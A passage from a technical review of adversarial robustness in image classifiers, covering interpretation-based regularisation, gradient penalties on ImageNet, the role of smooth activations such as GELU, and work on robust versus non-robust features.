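They tested this with a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and two teachers, one trained against l2 changes of up to 320/255 (about 1.25) and the other against changes of up to 80/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD-40 with l-infinity limits, a type of attack neither teacher was trained against. It includes the Jacobian penalty at two strengths, chosen to match the clean accuracy of each group.

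| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l2 limit 320/255 | 76.04% | 59.05% | 38.4% |
| Jacobian penalty, stronger | 78.93% | 42.22% | 11.23% |
| SmoothGrad targets from this teacher | 78.97% | 48.17% | 18.78% |
| Adversarial, l2 limit 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Jacobian penalty, weaker | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| SmoothGrad targets from this teacher | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
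| Plain gradient targets from this teacher | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.2% |
| Shuffled SmoothGrad targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |

At 8/255, matching the teacher's maps beat the Jacobian penalty by 7.6 points in the first group and 11.7 points in the second. Smaller gradients can't explain this, because the Jacobian penalty shrank the Jacobian more than interpretation regularisation did.

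The method has no advantage as a defence. It needs an adversarially trained teacher, so it saves no computing time, and the teacher trained for 80/255 beats every network trained on targets in all three columns. Noack and colleagues say that they did not intend a practical defence. The absolute accuracies may also be too high, because PGD-40 is weaker than AutoAttack and they averaged accuracy over three random starts. A stricter test would count an image as misclassified if the attack succeeded from any start.

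### Shuffled targets

A network might become more robust under this training merely because the last term shrinks its gradients. To test this, Noack and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each target map, so that it kept the same values but no longer marked any part of the object.

On MNIST, they shuffled the targets' pixels in ten stages, from 10% to 100%. At an l-infinity limit of 0.2, accuracy under PGD-40 was about 67% with intact targets and 54% with fully shuffled ones. The gradients became smaller as the shuffling increased, so networks with smaller gradients were easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, full shuffling lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 14.25% to 1.87%, slightly below the 2.51% achieved with the Jacobian penalty.

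The content of the targets therefore matters, but the control doesn't perfectly isolate its benefit. Shuffling a target removes its guidance, but training still pulls the gradient towards the resulting meaningless pattern, at a strength that Noack and colleagues had tuned for intact maps. This may be why shuffled targets did worse than the Jacobian penalty on MNIST, at 54% compared with 61%. A network trained with the size term alone would have been a cleaner comparison.

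It is also unclear whether the maps help because they are interpretable. A robust teacher's map records which pixels a robust network relies on, so a student could benefit from copying it even if no person could read it. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets, which look cleaner, mostly worked better than plain gradients from the same teacher. But SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby images, so its maps also carry information about how the teacher behaves on those images. And SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network, some of which highlighted a bird's head or the rear of an aeroplane, gave no more robustness than shuffled ones.

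### Targets without a robust teacher

Other researchers used the pictures themselves as the source of targets for the gradient. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020), by Chan, Tay and colleagues, introduced JARN, which trains the classifier so that its input gradient contains enough information to reconstruct a natural picture. A small extra network converts the gradient into a picture, and a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. The classifier and the small network train together to fool the discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network. Noack and colleagues report that JARN resists some l-infinity PGD attacks, especially when combined with some adversarial training, but that it is unclear whether this complicated procedure makes the network interpretable.

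In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained networks to make the gradient of each class score agree with pictures representative of that class, taken from real photographs or generative models. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

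Liu and colleagues used a JARN-style map to decide where a gradient penalty should apply. They compute the gradient at a noisy copy of the picture and convert it into a picture-like map M with a single small layer. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ_m · Σ (gradient at pixel value d)² + λ_j · ‖J‖_F²

where the sum includes only the pixel values whose entry in M is below a threshold. The network may stay sensitive to the parts of the picture that the map marks as important, while training suppresses sensitivity elsewhere. The Jacobian term still applies to every pixel.

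On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Liu and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy and 57.6% under seven-step PGD for a small ResNet-20, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for adversarial training and 84.8% and 51.8% for JARN. These robustness figures are hard to trust. CURE reached only 41.4% under PGD-20 with a much larger network. In another of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, 57.6% is the ResNet-20's accuracy under FGSM, and its accuracy under PGD is 53.7%. The description of that comparison also mentions adversarial training, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

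Liu and colleagues checked for gradient masking by strengthening the attack. Accuracy stopped falling once the perturbation limit reached 0.5, which they took as a good sign. But an attacker allowed to change every value by half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing by then. A plateau above that level would mean the attack was failing.

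They also repeated the human study of Ross and Doshi-Velez with 11 people and altered MNIST digits. People found the attacker's target the most plausible label for 20.2% of the pictures made on the new network, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary gradient penalty. The figures for the two older methods are identical to those from 2017, so they seem to come from the earlier participants. A difference of 3.8 percentage points between two small groups is weak evidence that selecting pixels makes a network easier to interpret.

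### Keeping explanations the same under attack

Training can also require an explanation to stay the same when the picture changes slightly, without prescribing what the explanation should look like. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) does this with class activation maps, which show how much each region of the last convolutional layer contributes to a class score. The contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant factor. Computing the maps requires no input gradient.

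Let I(x, k) be the map for class k, y the correct class and y′ the class that the attacker achieves with the altered picture x′. Boopathy and colleagues proved that every successful attack satisfies

½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ ) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) )

where f is the class score. For example, suppose that the correct class has a score of 5 and the other class a score of 2. The attack must close a gap of 3, so the changes in the two scores must add up to at least 3. Each score is the sum of its map, so the two maps must also change by at least 3 in total. If training keeps the left-hand side below 1.5 for every allowed perturbation, none of them can make the second class win.

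The penalty is the largest change in the maps that an allowed perturbation can cause. Since the defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, Boopathy and colleagues weight the wrong classes by their predicted probabilities. One version of the method searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and another uses an ordinary PGD attack to find the perturbation that raises the classification loss most. Both take 10 attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Boopathy and colleagues don't train on the adversarial loss, as they emphasise, but they still have to search for perturbations, so theirs is a worst-case penalty by the definitions used here.

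The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 steps.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Map penalty, correct class only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Map penalty, correct and wrong classes | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |

The full penalty does best at the larger limits. The version for the correct class alone does badly, as the theorem suggests, because an attacker can raise another class's score without changing the correct class's map. But adversarial training is unusually weak here, keeping 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas networks trained this way usually keep more than 40%. The network was small, and the training program raised the perturbation limit gradually, reaching 8/255 only at the end. The figures appear to rest on just 200 test pictures.

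The maps did become more stable. On Restricted ImageNet, Boopathy and colleagues perturbed images by up to 8/255 to alter the maps without changing the prediction, then measured the rank correlation between the original and altered maps. The correlation was 0.95 with their penalty, 0.88 with adversarial training and 0.67 with ordinary training.

The theorem has less to do with interpretability than the title suggests, because it holds for any way of dividing a score into parts that add up to it. For example, a "map" that spread each score evenly over all positions would satisfy the theorem but explain nothing. Penalising changes in that map would only penalise changes in the scores. The method therefore resembles TRADES, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, and its robustness could come entirely from keeping the scores stable.

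### Aligning gradients with the picture

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, use the simplest target of all, the input itself. In each of the first three layers, they reward a high cosine between the layer's values F and the gradient of the loss with respect to those values:

total loss = ordinary loss + Σ βᵢ · (1 − cos(Fᵢ, ∇L with respect to Fᵢ))

Gradient-feature alignment uses only clean pictures but requires double backpropagation. The argument for it is that if the gradient is parallel to the picture, a small perturbation perpendicular to the picture leaves the loss unchanged to first order. A perturbation parallel to the picture mostly changes its contrast, which should not alter what the picture shows.

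This argument leaves out curvature, and the penalty could also cause gradient masking. Attacks that follow the gradient would start by changing the contrast, which is harmless. DeepFool seems to have done this, since the perturbations it found were largely parallel to the image. Lin and colleagues report that DeepFool and another optimisation-based attack needed perturbations 20 to 30 times as large to fool their networks, and they take this as evidence of stronger decision boundaries. It could equally mean that the attacks missed smaller perturbations in other directions.

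Their set of attacks tests robustness better than a short PGD run. It includes APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, a targeted version of APGD, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, they report that a small network trained with the penalty was up to 15.2 points more accurate than an adversarially trained one under APGD, and up to 24.7 points more accurate under FGSM. The lead is smaller under APGD, the stronger attack, and both attacks use gradients.

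Lin and colleagues also attacked only the test images that every compared network classified correctly, so their results do not reflect differences in clean accuracy. Their percentages are not comparable with AutoAttack figures because they plotted accuracy for each attack separately instead of combining the attacks.

The alignment between the gradient and the input carried over poorly to new pictures. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training pictures but 0.54 on test pictures, an angle of about 57 degrees. Because the gradient was far from parallel to the input on the test pictures, which are the ones that matter for robustness, the first-order argument doesn't explain much of the measured robustness.

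### Gradients that follow edges

The best evidence that sensible gradients can produce robustness comes from ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the saliency maps of robust networks are bright along the edges in a picture, while those of ordinary networks are brighter in flat areas. They trained a Swin Transformer to have gradients that follow the edges, in three steps:

1. Compute an edge map by measuring how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, then squaring the two values and adding them.
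2. Draw a class at random, favouring those that the network considers likely, and compute the gradient of its score.
3. Reward a high cosine between this gradient and the edge map.

This method needs no teacher, attack or explicit limit on gradient size. The table compares the resulting network with two others under AutoAttack at 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation with the edge map on a logarithmic scale.

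| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Saliency map and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge regularisation | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Edge regularisation reached 35% accuracy under AutoAttack on a thousand classes, about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. In the same study, a penalty on the size of the gradient did much better. Still, the 35% is real robustness, and it came from a rule about where and in which direction the gradient points.

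Two variants of the rule failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to the gradient of the loss instead of a class score, training made no progress in 27 epochs. When they applied it to the saliency map, which contains only absolute values, training succeeded and the map came to resemble the image, but the network was not robust. The magnitude of its gradient followed the image's edges, but the sign flipped from pixel to pixel.

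### Cause or side effect?

The failed saliency-map variant is a counterexample to the simplest form of the claim, that training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. A network can have a saliency map that looks right to people and still be easy to fool, because the map leaves out the signs of the gradients.

Some theory supports a narrower claim, that the direction of the signed gradient causes robustness. In the linear case that Etmann and colleagues started from, the distance to the decision boundary depends on the direction of the weights but not on their size. So a rule about direction could plausibly work without a limit on size.

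Deep networks weaken this argument in two ways. First, a decision depends on the difference between two class scores, but edge regularisation constrains each score separately. For example, if the edge map is (1, 0) and two classes have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), each gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the edge map, but their difference, (0, 2), is perpendicular to it. This may have happened to some extent, since the loss gradient, which depends only on differences between scores, followed the edges less closely in the edge-regularised network than in the adversarially trained one.

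Second, the gradient can change direction within the perturbation limit. A rule that applies to every training picture may reduce such changes, because a small perturbation barely alters a picture's strong edges and so barely changes the target direction. If so, the rule also smooths the network, and that smoothness could be what makes it robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the successful network's gradients as both image-like and smooth, whereas the gradients in the failed variants were not smooth. They measured gradient size and curvature for the ordinary, gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks, but not for the edge-regularised one. Their conclusion that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness goes further than the experiment supports.

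Noack and colleagues' experiment with shuffled targets rules out gradient size as the whole explanation for the gain in robustness, but they didn't measure curvature, which could still explain it. To separate the effect of curvature from that of interpretable gradients, someone would have to train networks with the same gradient size and curvature, some with gradients that follow the object and some without, and compare them under AutoAttack.

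## 2024 to 2026: gradient penalties on networks with smooth activations

By 2023, researchers commonly believed that gradient penalties could not compete with adversarial training, especially on ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman's penalised ImageNet network had only about 4% top-5 accuracy at 8/255, and Seck, Loosli and Canu had reported in 2019 that an l1 gradient penalty gave limited robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues challenged this belief in 2024 with an ImageNet network that was trained only on clean images and came within five points of adversarial training.

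The older view persisted. At the same computer-vision conference, *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) argued that gradient penalties smooth the conditional or joint probability of labels and pictures instead of the probability of the pictures themselves, which can limit robustness.

### An ImageNet network trained on clean pictures

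The loss is an l1 gradient penalty of the kind that follows from the tangent approximation:

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/s) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

L is the cross-entropy, ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 is the standard deviation by which the training program divides pixel values before they enter the network. A change of ε in a pixel therefore changes the network's input by ε/s. If the two terms had equal weights, their sum would be proportional to the linear estimate of the worst loss for pixel changes of up to 4/255. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the cross-entropy, so the network in effect trains on the linear estimate for 6/255.

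The network was a Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that relates picture patches within small windows. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a publicly available version that had been trained in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs, which took about a week on eight graphics cards. They used the recipe from the best adversarial training on ImageNet at the time, which included randomly altering and blending the training pictures and averaging the network's weights over time. To train with the penalty, they halved the learning rate and changed the warm-up, the first few epochs in which the learning rate rises from a very low value.

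The choice of learning rate and optimiser matters more than usual here. The input gradient of an ordinary Swin-B is about a hundred times as large as that of an adversarially trained one, so the penalty starts out very large and falls quickly. Accuracy crashed when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its steps to the size of recent gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that this contributed to earlier failures.

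The table compares the result with adversarial training that used three PGD steps at 4/255. Accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack.

| Perturbation limit | Gradient penalty | Adversarial, PGD-3 | Lead of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 77.8% | 77.2% | −0.6 points |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 points |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 points |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 points |

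A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training. The penalty took 37% less time than adversarial training, almost exactly as expected, since it needs five network passes instead of eight. It still took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

A heavier penalty narrows the gap a little. With weights of 0.6 and 1.4, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.5%, the highest value that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found, while clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. Those weights correspond to the linear estimate for a perturbation of about 9/255, more than twice the limit in the test. The penalty probably has to be set for a larger perturbation than the test allows because the tangent underestimates the worst loss, as it did for the logistic classifier in the worked example. They obtained these results by fine-tuning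 the first penalised network for 30 epochs at each setting instead of training every network in full.

### Why ReLU units get in the way

The formula was not new, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute its success this time to the activation function. Older networks mostly use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Swin Transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. So does SiLU, also called Swish, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)).

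To isolate the effect, they replaced the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU. This reduced its accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned each version for three epochs, including the one that kept its ReLU units. They then trained every version for 50 epochs, once with the penalty and cross-entropy weighted equally, and once with PGD-3.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
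|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its clean accuracy, so the problem was failed training rather than false robustness.

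A network with one unit illustrates the likely reason. Let the score be w · a(ux + b), where a is the activation, u and w are weights and b is the bias, which sets the input at which the unit switches on. Write z for ux + b. The input gradient is

w · u · a′(z)

and if the slope a′(z) is positive, the derivative of the gradient's absolute value with respect to the bias is

|w · u| · a″(z)

The second derivative a″ of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) differentiates the output of a one-hidden-layer network twice with respect to a bias and obtains the same factor, a″.

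For example, with w = 1, u = 2 and z = 0.1, GELU gives an input gradient of 1.16. The derivative of that gradient with respect to the bias is 1.58, and lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces the gradient to 1.00. With ReLU, the gradient is 2 and its derivative with respect to the bias is 0. Lowering the bias by 0.05 leaves the gradient at 2, but lowering it by 0.15 switches the unit off and reduces the gradient to 0. Gradient descent on the penalty does not lower the bias, because the penalty's slope with respect to the bias is 0 at the starting point.

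The penalty can still shrink the weights u and w of a ReLU unit, but this also weakens the unit's response to useful features. In a real classifier, a bias also affects the penalty through the predicted probabilities, because the loss gradient contains the factor ŷ − y. With ReLU units, a small change in bias can affect the penalty only in this way. On a correctly classified picture, such a change lowers the penalty by making the network more confident, which doesn't make the scores less steep. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue more generally that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on it is not guaranteed to work.

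Smooth activations may also have contributed to the improvement that Qin and colleagues saw when they retrained CURE, which also differentiates through input gradients.

The table shows that a ReLU network did poorly with a gradient penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. The comparison covers only one penalty strength and one training recipe, so it doesn't establish that gradient penalties fail on ReLU networks in general. Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept its ReLU units and lost no clean accuracy to a gradient penalty, though its robustness under attack is unknown.

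### How sharply an activation should bend

If smooth activations help, an even smoother one might seem better. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for adversarial training. They used activations with an adjustable corner, such as

a(z) = z / (1 + e^(−αz))

This is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2, compared with α/4 for one related family and α for another.

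They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole number α from 1 to 50 in each of the three families, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The families' curves differed when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the activation's largest second derivative, up to a value of 15. Robust accuracy peaked when this derivative was between 4 and 10, and the same range was best for a larger network, for CIFAR-100 and for three variants of adversarial training. The family above reached 54.79% with a largest second derivative of 7, compared with 51.69% for GELU (where it is about 0.8), 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU (0.5).

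Each figure comes from a single training run, but the peak is so consistent that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation is less certain. Yu and colleagues propose that a unit with too little curvature is almost linear, which limits what the network can learn, while too much curvature makes the loss bend sharply as the weights change. They found that the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, not the picture, was lowest when the unit's curvature was between 4 and 10, but they measured this in networks with ordinary training.

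The largest second derivative can't be the whole story either. ELU, another smooth activation, has a value of 1.0 and did worse than SiLU, at 43.11%. And the sharper units don't let a network compute anything new, because

z / (1 + e^(−14z)) = SiLU(14z) / 14

A SiLU network can compute the same function if its incoming weights and biases are 14 times larger and its outgoing weights are 14 times smaller. The best range must therefore reflect how training proceeds from the usual starting weights. This could be why SiLU scored 3.3 points below ReLU in these tests but 1.8 points above it in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

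The best α may well be different for gradient penalties, which Yu and colleagues did not test. In the one-unit example, a sharper corner makes a″ larger but confines it to a narrower range of z. With α = 14, most of the change in slope happens within 0.2 of zero. If z has a standard deviation of 1 across pictures, only about a sixth of them would contribute much to the penalty's gradient with respect to the bias. With SiLU, nearly all of them would. GELU and SiLU both worked with the penalty even though their α values are far below 4. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines a gradient penalty with α between 4 and 10, though it would be easy to run.

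### Why the gap grows with the perturbation limit

A small slope at the clean image gives limited protection if the loss curves, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both the slope and the curvature of the loss in their Swin networks. Their last measure, the local linearity error, compares the loss at a point between two random perturbations with the value a straight line between their losses would give.

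| Average at clean ImageNet pictures | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial, PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (l2) | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Local linearity error | 0.00355 | 0.0000186 | 0.0000082 |

The first two rows are surprising because the penalty contains no term for curvature, yet it lowered the curvature about as much as adversarial training did. One possible reason is that the training pictures are randomly altered in every epoch, so the penalty acts at many points around each picture, and a smooth network can hardly be flat at all of them and steep in between. The values behind the averages differ enormously between pictures, particularly for the ordinary network.

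Adversarial training already does better in the third row, which covers points up to 4/255 away. The difference became clearer when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved step by step from a clean picture towards an adversarial example made with five-step PGD. Very close to the picture, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its loss, gradient and curvature rose much faster than those of the adversarially trained network. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean pictures, becoming smooth exactly where the penalty applies.

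This fits the widening gap in the AutoAttack results. Under 100-step PGD at limits up to 32/255, the gap grew further but stayed below ten points. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison at small limits may favor the penalty, because adversarial training at 1/255 or 2/255 would probably beat the network trained for 4/255.

One remedy is to apply the penalty away from the clean picture. Ten more epochs of training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4/255 added to the pictures raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%, so random directions evidently do little to find the places where the loss steepens. Applying the penalty to PGD-3 adversarial examples gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone, but that network started from the adversarially trained one, and the method again requires searching for adversarial examples during training.

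### What the two kinds of robust gradient have in common

The input gradients of the penalised network and the adversarially trained network are hard to tell apart by eye, and both show the outlines of the photograph. Both networks' saliency maps had an average correlation of +0.56 with the edges in the picture, compared with −0.45 for the ordinary network. The perturbations that PGD found for the two robust networks also resembled the picture, though less closely.

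Their separate experiment with edge regularisation tested whether such gradients cause robustness. This result concerns the reverse, whether training for robustness produces such gradients. A penalty that restricts only the size of the gradient produced the same preference for edges as adversarial training, so this kind of clarity doesn't depend on training with adversarial examples. The result is little evidence about whether the maps are faithful, because an edge map of the whole photograph includes the edges of irrelevant objects, and a gradient could follow those too. For the same reason, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the figure understates how closely robust gradients follow the edges of the relevant object.

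The gradients do differ in two ways. The first is on misclassified clean pictures, where the adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient and the penalised network often has a small one. The penalty applies to every training picture, including those the network gets wrong. Flattening the loss around a wrong answer does not improve robust accuracy, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

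The other difference is that the adversarially trained network's gradient contains more values close to zero, almost all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues wondered whether this reflects the special role of green in camera sensors, but testing that would require unprocessed photographs. Doubling the penalty on green slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Gradients can also become sparser without adversarial training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares adversarial training with a penalty on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. In two-layer networks on CIFAR-2, a small image task, the two methods gave comparable robustness and both made the gradients sparser, but the penalty had the larger effect on sparsity.

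### Is the robustness real, and is the comparison fair?

Small gradients are the classic sign of gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks from 100 to 200 raised the success rate by 0.02 points.
- Adding the further attacks of AutoAttack's extended version raised it by 0.08 points.
- Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% under white-box PGD. With masked gradients, the transferred attack might have been the stronger one.
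- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation limit grew.

The results under PGD and AutoAttack also differed by only about 2.4 points. Together with the curvature measurements, this is good evidence that the robustness is real. An attack designed for this network could still lower the measured robustness somewhat, as it could for any defence without a formal guarantee.

Starting from pretrained weights is a more serious limitation. Both methods started from the same weights, so this doesn't bias the comparison directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues justify it with earlier findings that pretraining changes the results of adversarial training only in degree, but those findings don't cover penalties. Nobody knows whether a Swin-B could be trained with the penalty from random weights, when it would have to learn to recognise objects while the penalty limits its sensitivity.

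The penalty's 38% saving in passes is relative to PGD-3. That comparison is reasonable, since the best ImageNet results of the time came from PGD-3, but other forms of adversarial training need less compute. Counted the same way, two-step PGD would need six passes per batch, which would reduce the saving to 17%. One-step training needs four, fewer than the penalty.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested one single-step method, FGSM training with a random start. At epoch 43, its accuracy under PGD-10 was only 0.8 points below that of penalty training. It then collapsed through catastrophic overfitting, and by epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the penalty did not collapse, which is a practical advantage. FGSM training had remained stable at this limit in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet tests, so the longer training may have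 caused the collapse here.

But a random start is one of the weaker safeguards against this collapse. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and needs no extra computation, although *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even N-FGSM collapses at larger limits. Other safeguards may not transfer easily to a thousand classes. For example, NuAT penalizes the difference between the scores of clean and attacked pictures. According to *SORA* (2026), the usual penalty weight of 4 suits datasets with around ten classes, but training collapsed on datasets with more classes, and the weight had to be lowered to 1. The most informative comparison for the gradient penalty would be a Swin-B trained on ImageNet with N-FGSM or FGSM-PGI, but that comparison is missing.

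The penalty looks less impressive on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 for 300 epochs and tested it at 8/255. The penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for their adversarial training. That baseline was weak, since PGD-10 training was about six points more robust in You and Lee's tests of a similar network. You and Lee's N-FGSM network also beat the penalised one by 3.5 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 points under AutoAttack.

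Comparisons between laboratories need some caution, because the training recipe can affect the results as much as the method does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports only 74.73% clean accuracy and 41.65% under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, on a larger WideResNet. Its own one-step method, which prevents the collapse by changing the norm of the attack instead of adding noise, reached 79.81% and 42.43%. All the networks trained with these one-step methods were still more robust than the penalised network.

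### Later penalties

No independent group seems to have repeated the ImageNet result. The penalties that followed in 2025 and 2026 were tested on smaller images, and most of the tests were weaker.

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, which is the length of its longest row. The penalty therefore acts on whichever class score is most sensitive to the picture. The method estimates the norm from products of the Jacobian with vectors, without computing the whole matrix. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it improved a WideResNet's clean accuracy and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD, though these two attacks alone can't rule out gradient masking. The penalty still beat the others when it was updated only once every few training steps, which added almost no training time. If that held on ImageNet, it would weaken the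 main practical objection to attack-free penalties.

*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalises only the gradient's high-frequency components, the rapid variations from pixel to pixel. It reports that this can more than double the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under a strong attack, so doubling is a modest claim.

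Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, come closest to a new test of smooth activations. They replaced ReLU with polynomials whose coefficients the network learns, and penalised the Jacobian of every layer with respect to the input. In a tiny MNIST network, the penalty lowered the average input gradient by about half with polynomial units, from 0.224 to 0.109, and by 28% with ReLU units, from 0.169 to 0.122. This agrees with the idea that penalties work better on smooth units, though they can also work on ReLU units, and smaller gradients don't guarantee accuracy under attack. An ordinary gradient penalty barely changed the gradients of either network, so its weight was probably too low for a useful comparison.

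Johnson and Rim's penalty avoids the problem with ReLU differently, because it needs no input gradient. It did not lower clean accuracy on MNIST, which was 99.53% with the penalty, 99.48% with ordinary training and 99.46% with forty-step adversarial training. Johnson and Rim point out that a loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect, since every network scored above 99.4%.

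## 2019 to 2026: what robust training does to a network's internal features

### Pictures that activate a single unit

Clearer saliency maps don't show whether robust training also makes a network's inner workings easier to understand. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the last hidden layer, whose values the network combines linearly into class scores. For one unit of this layer at a time, they followed the gradient to change a picture so as to maximize the unit's value.

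The resulting pictures mostly looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting picture for an ordinary ResNet-50, but an adversarially trained one produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. Each of its units gave the same kind of pattern whether the search began from a photograph or from noise. Engstrom and colleagues did not need the rules favouring natural-looking images that earlier researchers had added to improve such pictures for ordinary networks. Those rules make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

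People judged these pictures by eye, and the method follows the input gradient, which robust training makes clearer. A picture could therefore be recognisable because the path from the pixels to the unit is smoother, rather than because the unit has a single meaning. The test photographs that activated a unit most strongly showed the same pattern, and this check doesn't depend on the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate it with two randomly chosen units.

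They also altered one photograph until its values across the whole layer closely matched those of another. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original. With the robust network, it came to resemble the other photograph, even when that photograph showed a kind of object missing from the training data. A close match in the robust network required a much larger l2 limit than the one used in training. Two pictures with similar values in this layer of the robust network therefore tend to look similar to people, which is not true of ordinary networks. The experiment shows what information the layer holds, but not how the earlier layers compute it.

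### Predictive features that people can't see

If robust networks respond to stripes and limbs, what do ordinary networks respond to? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they use patterns that are informative but fragile. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

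E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

For example, suppose a classifier has two measurements of each picture. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the second measurement alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. But an attacker has to change the second by only 0.4 to move it from one class's average to the other's, compared with 2 for the first.

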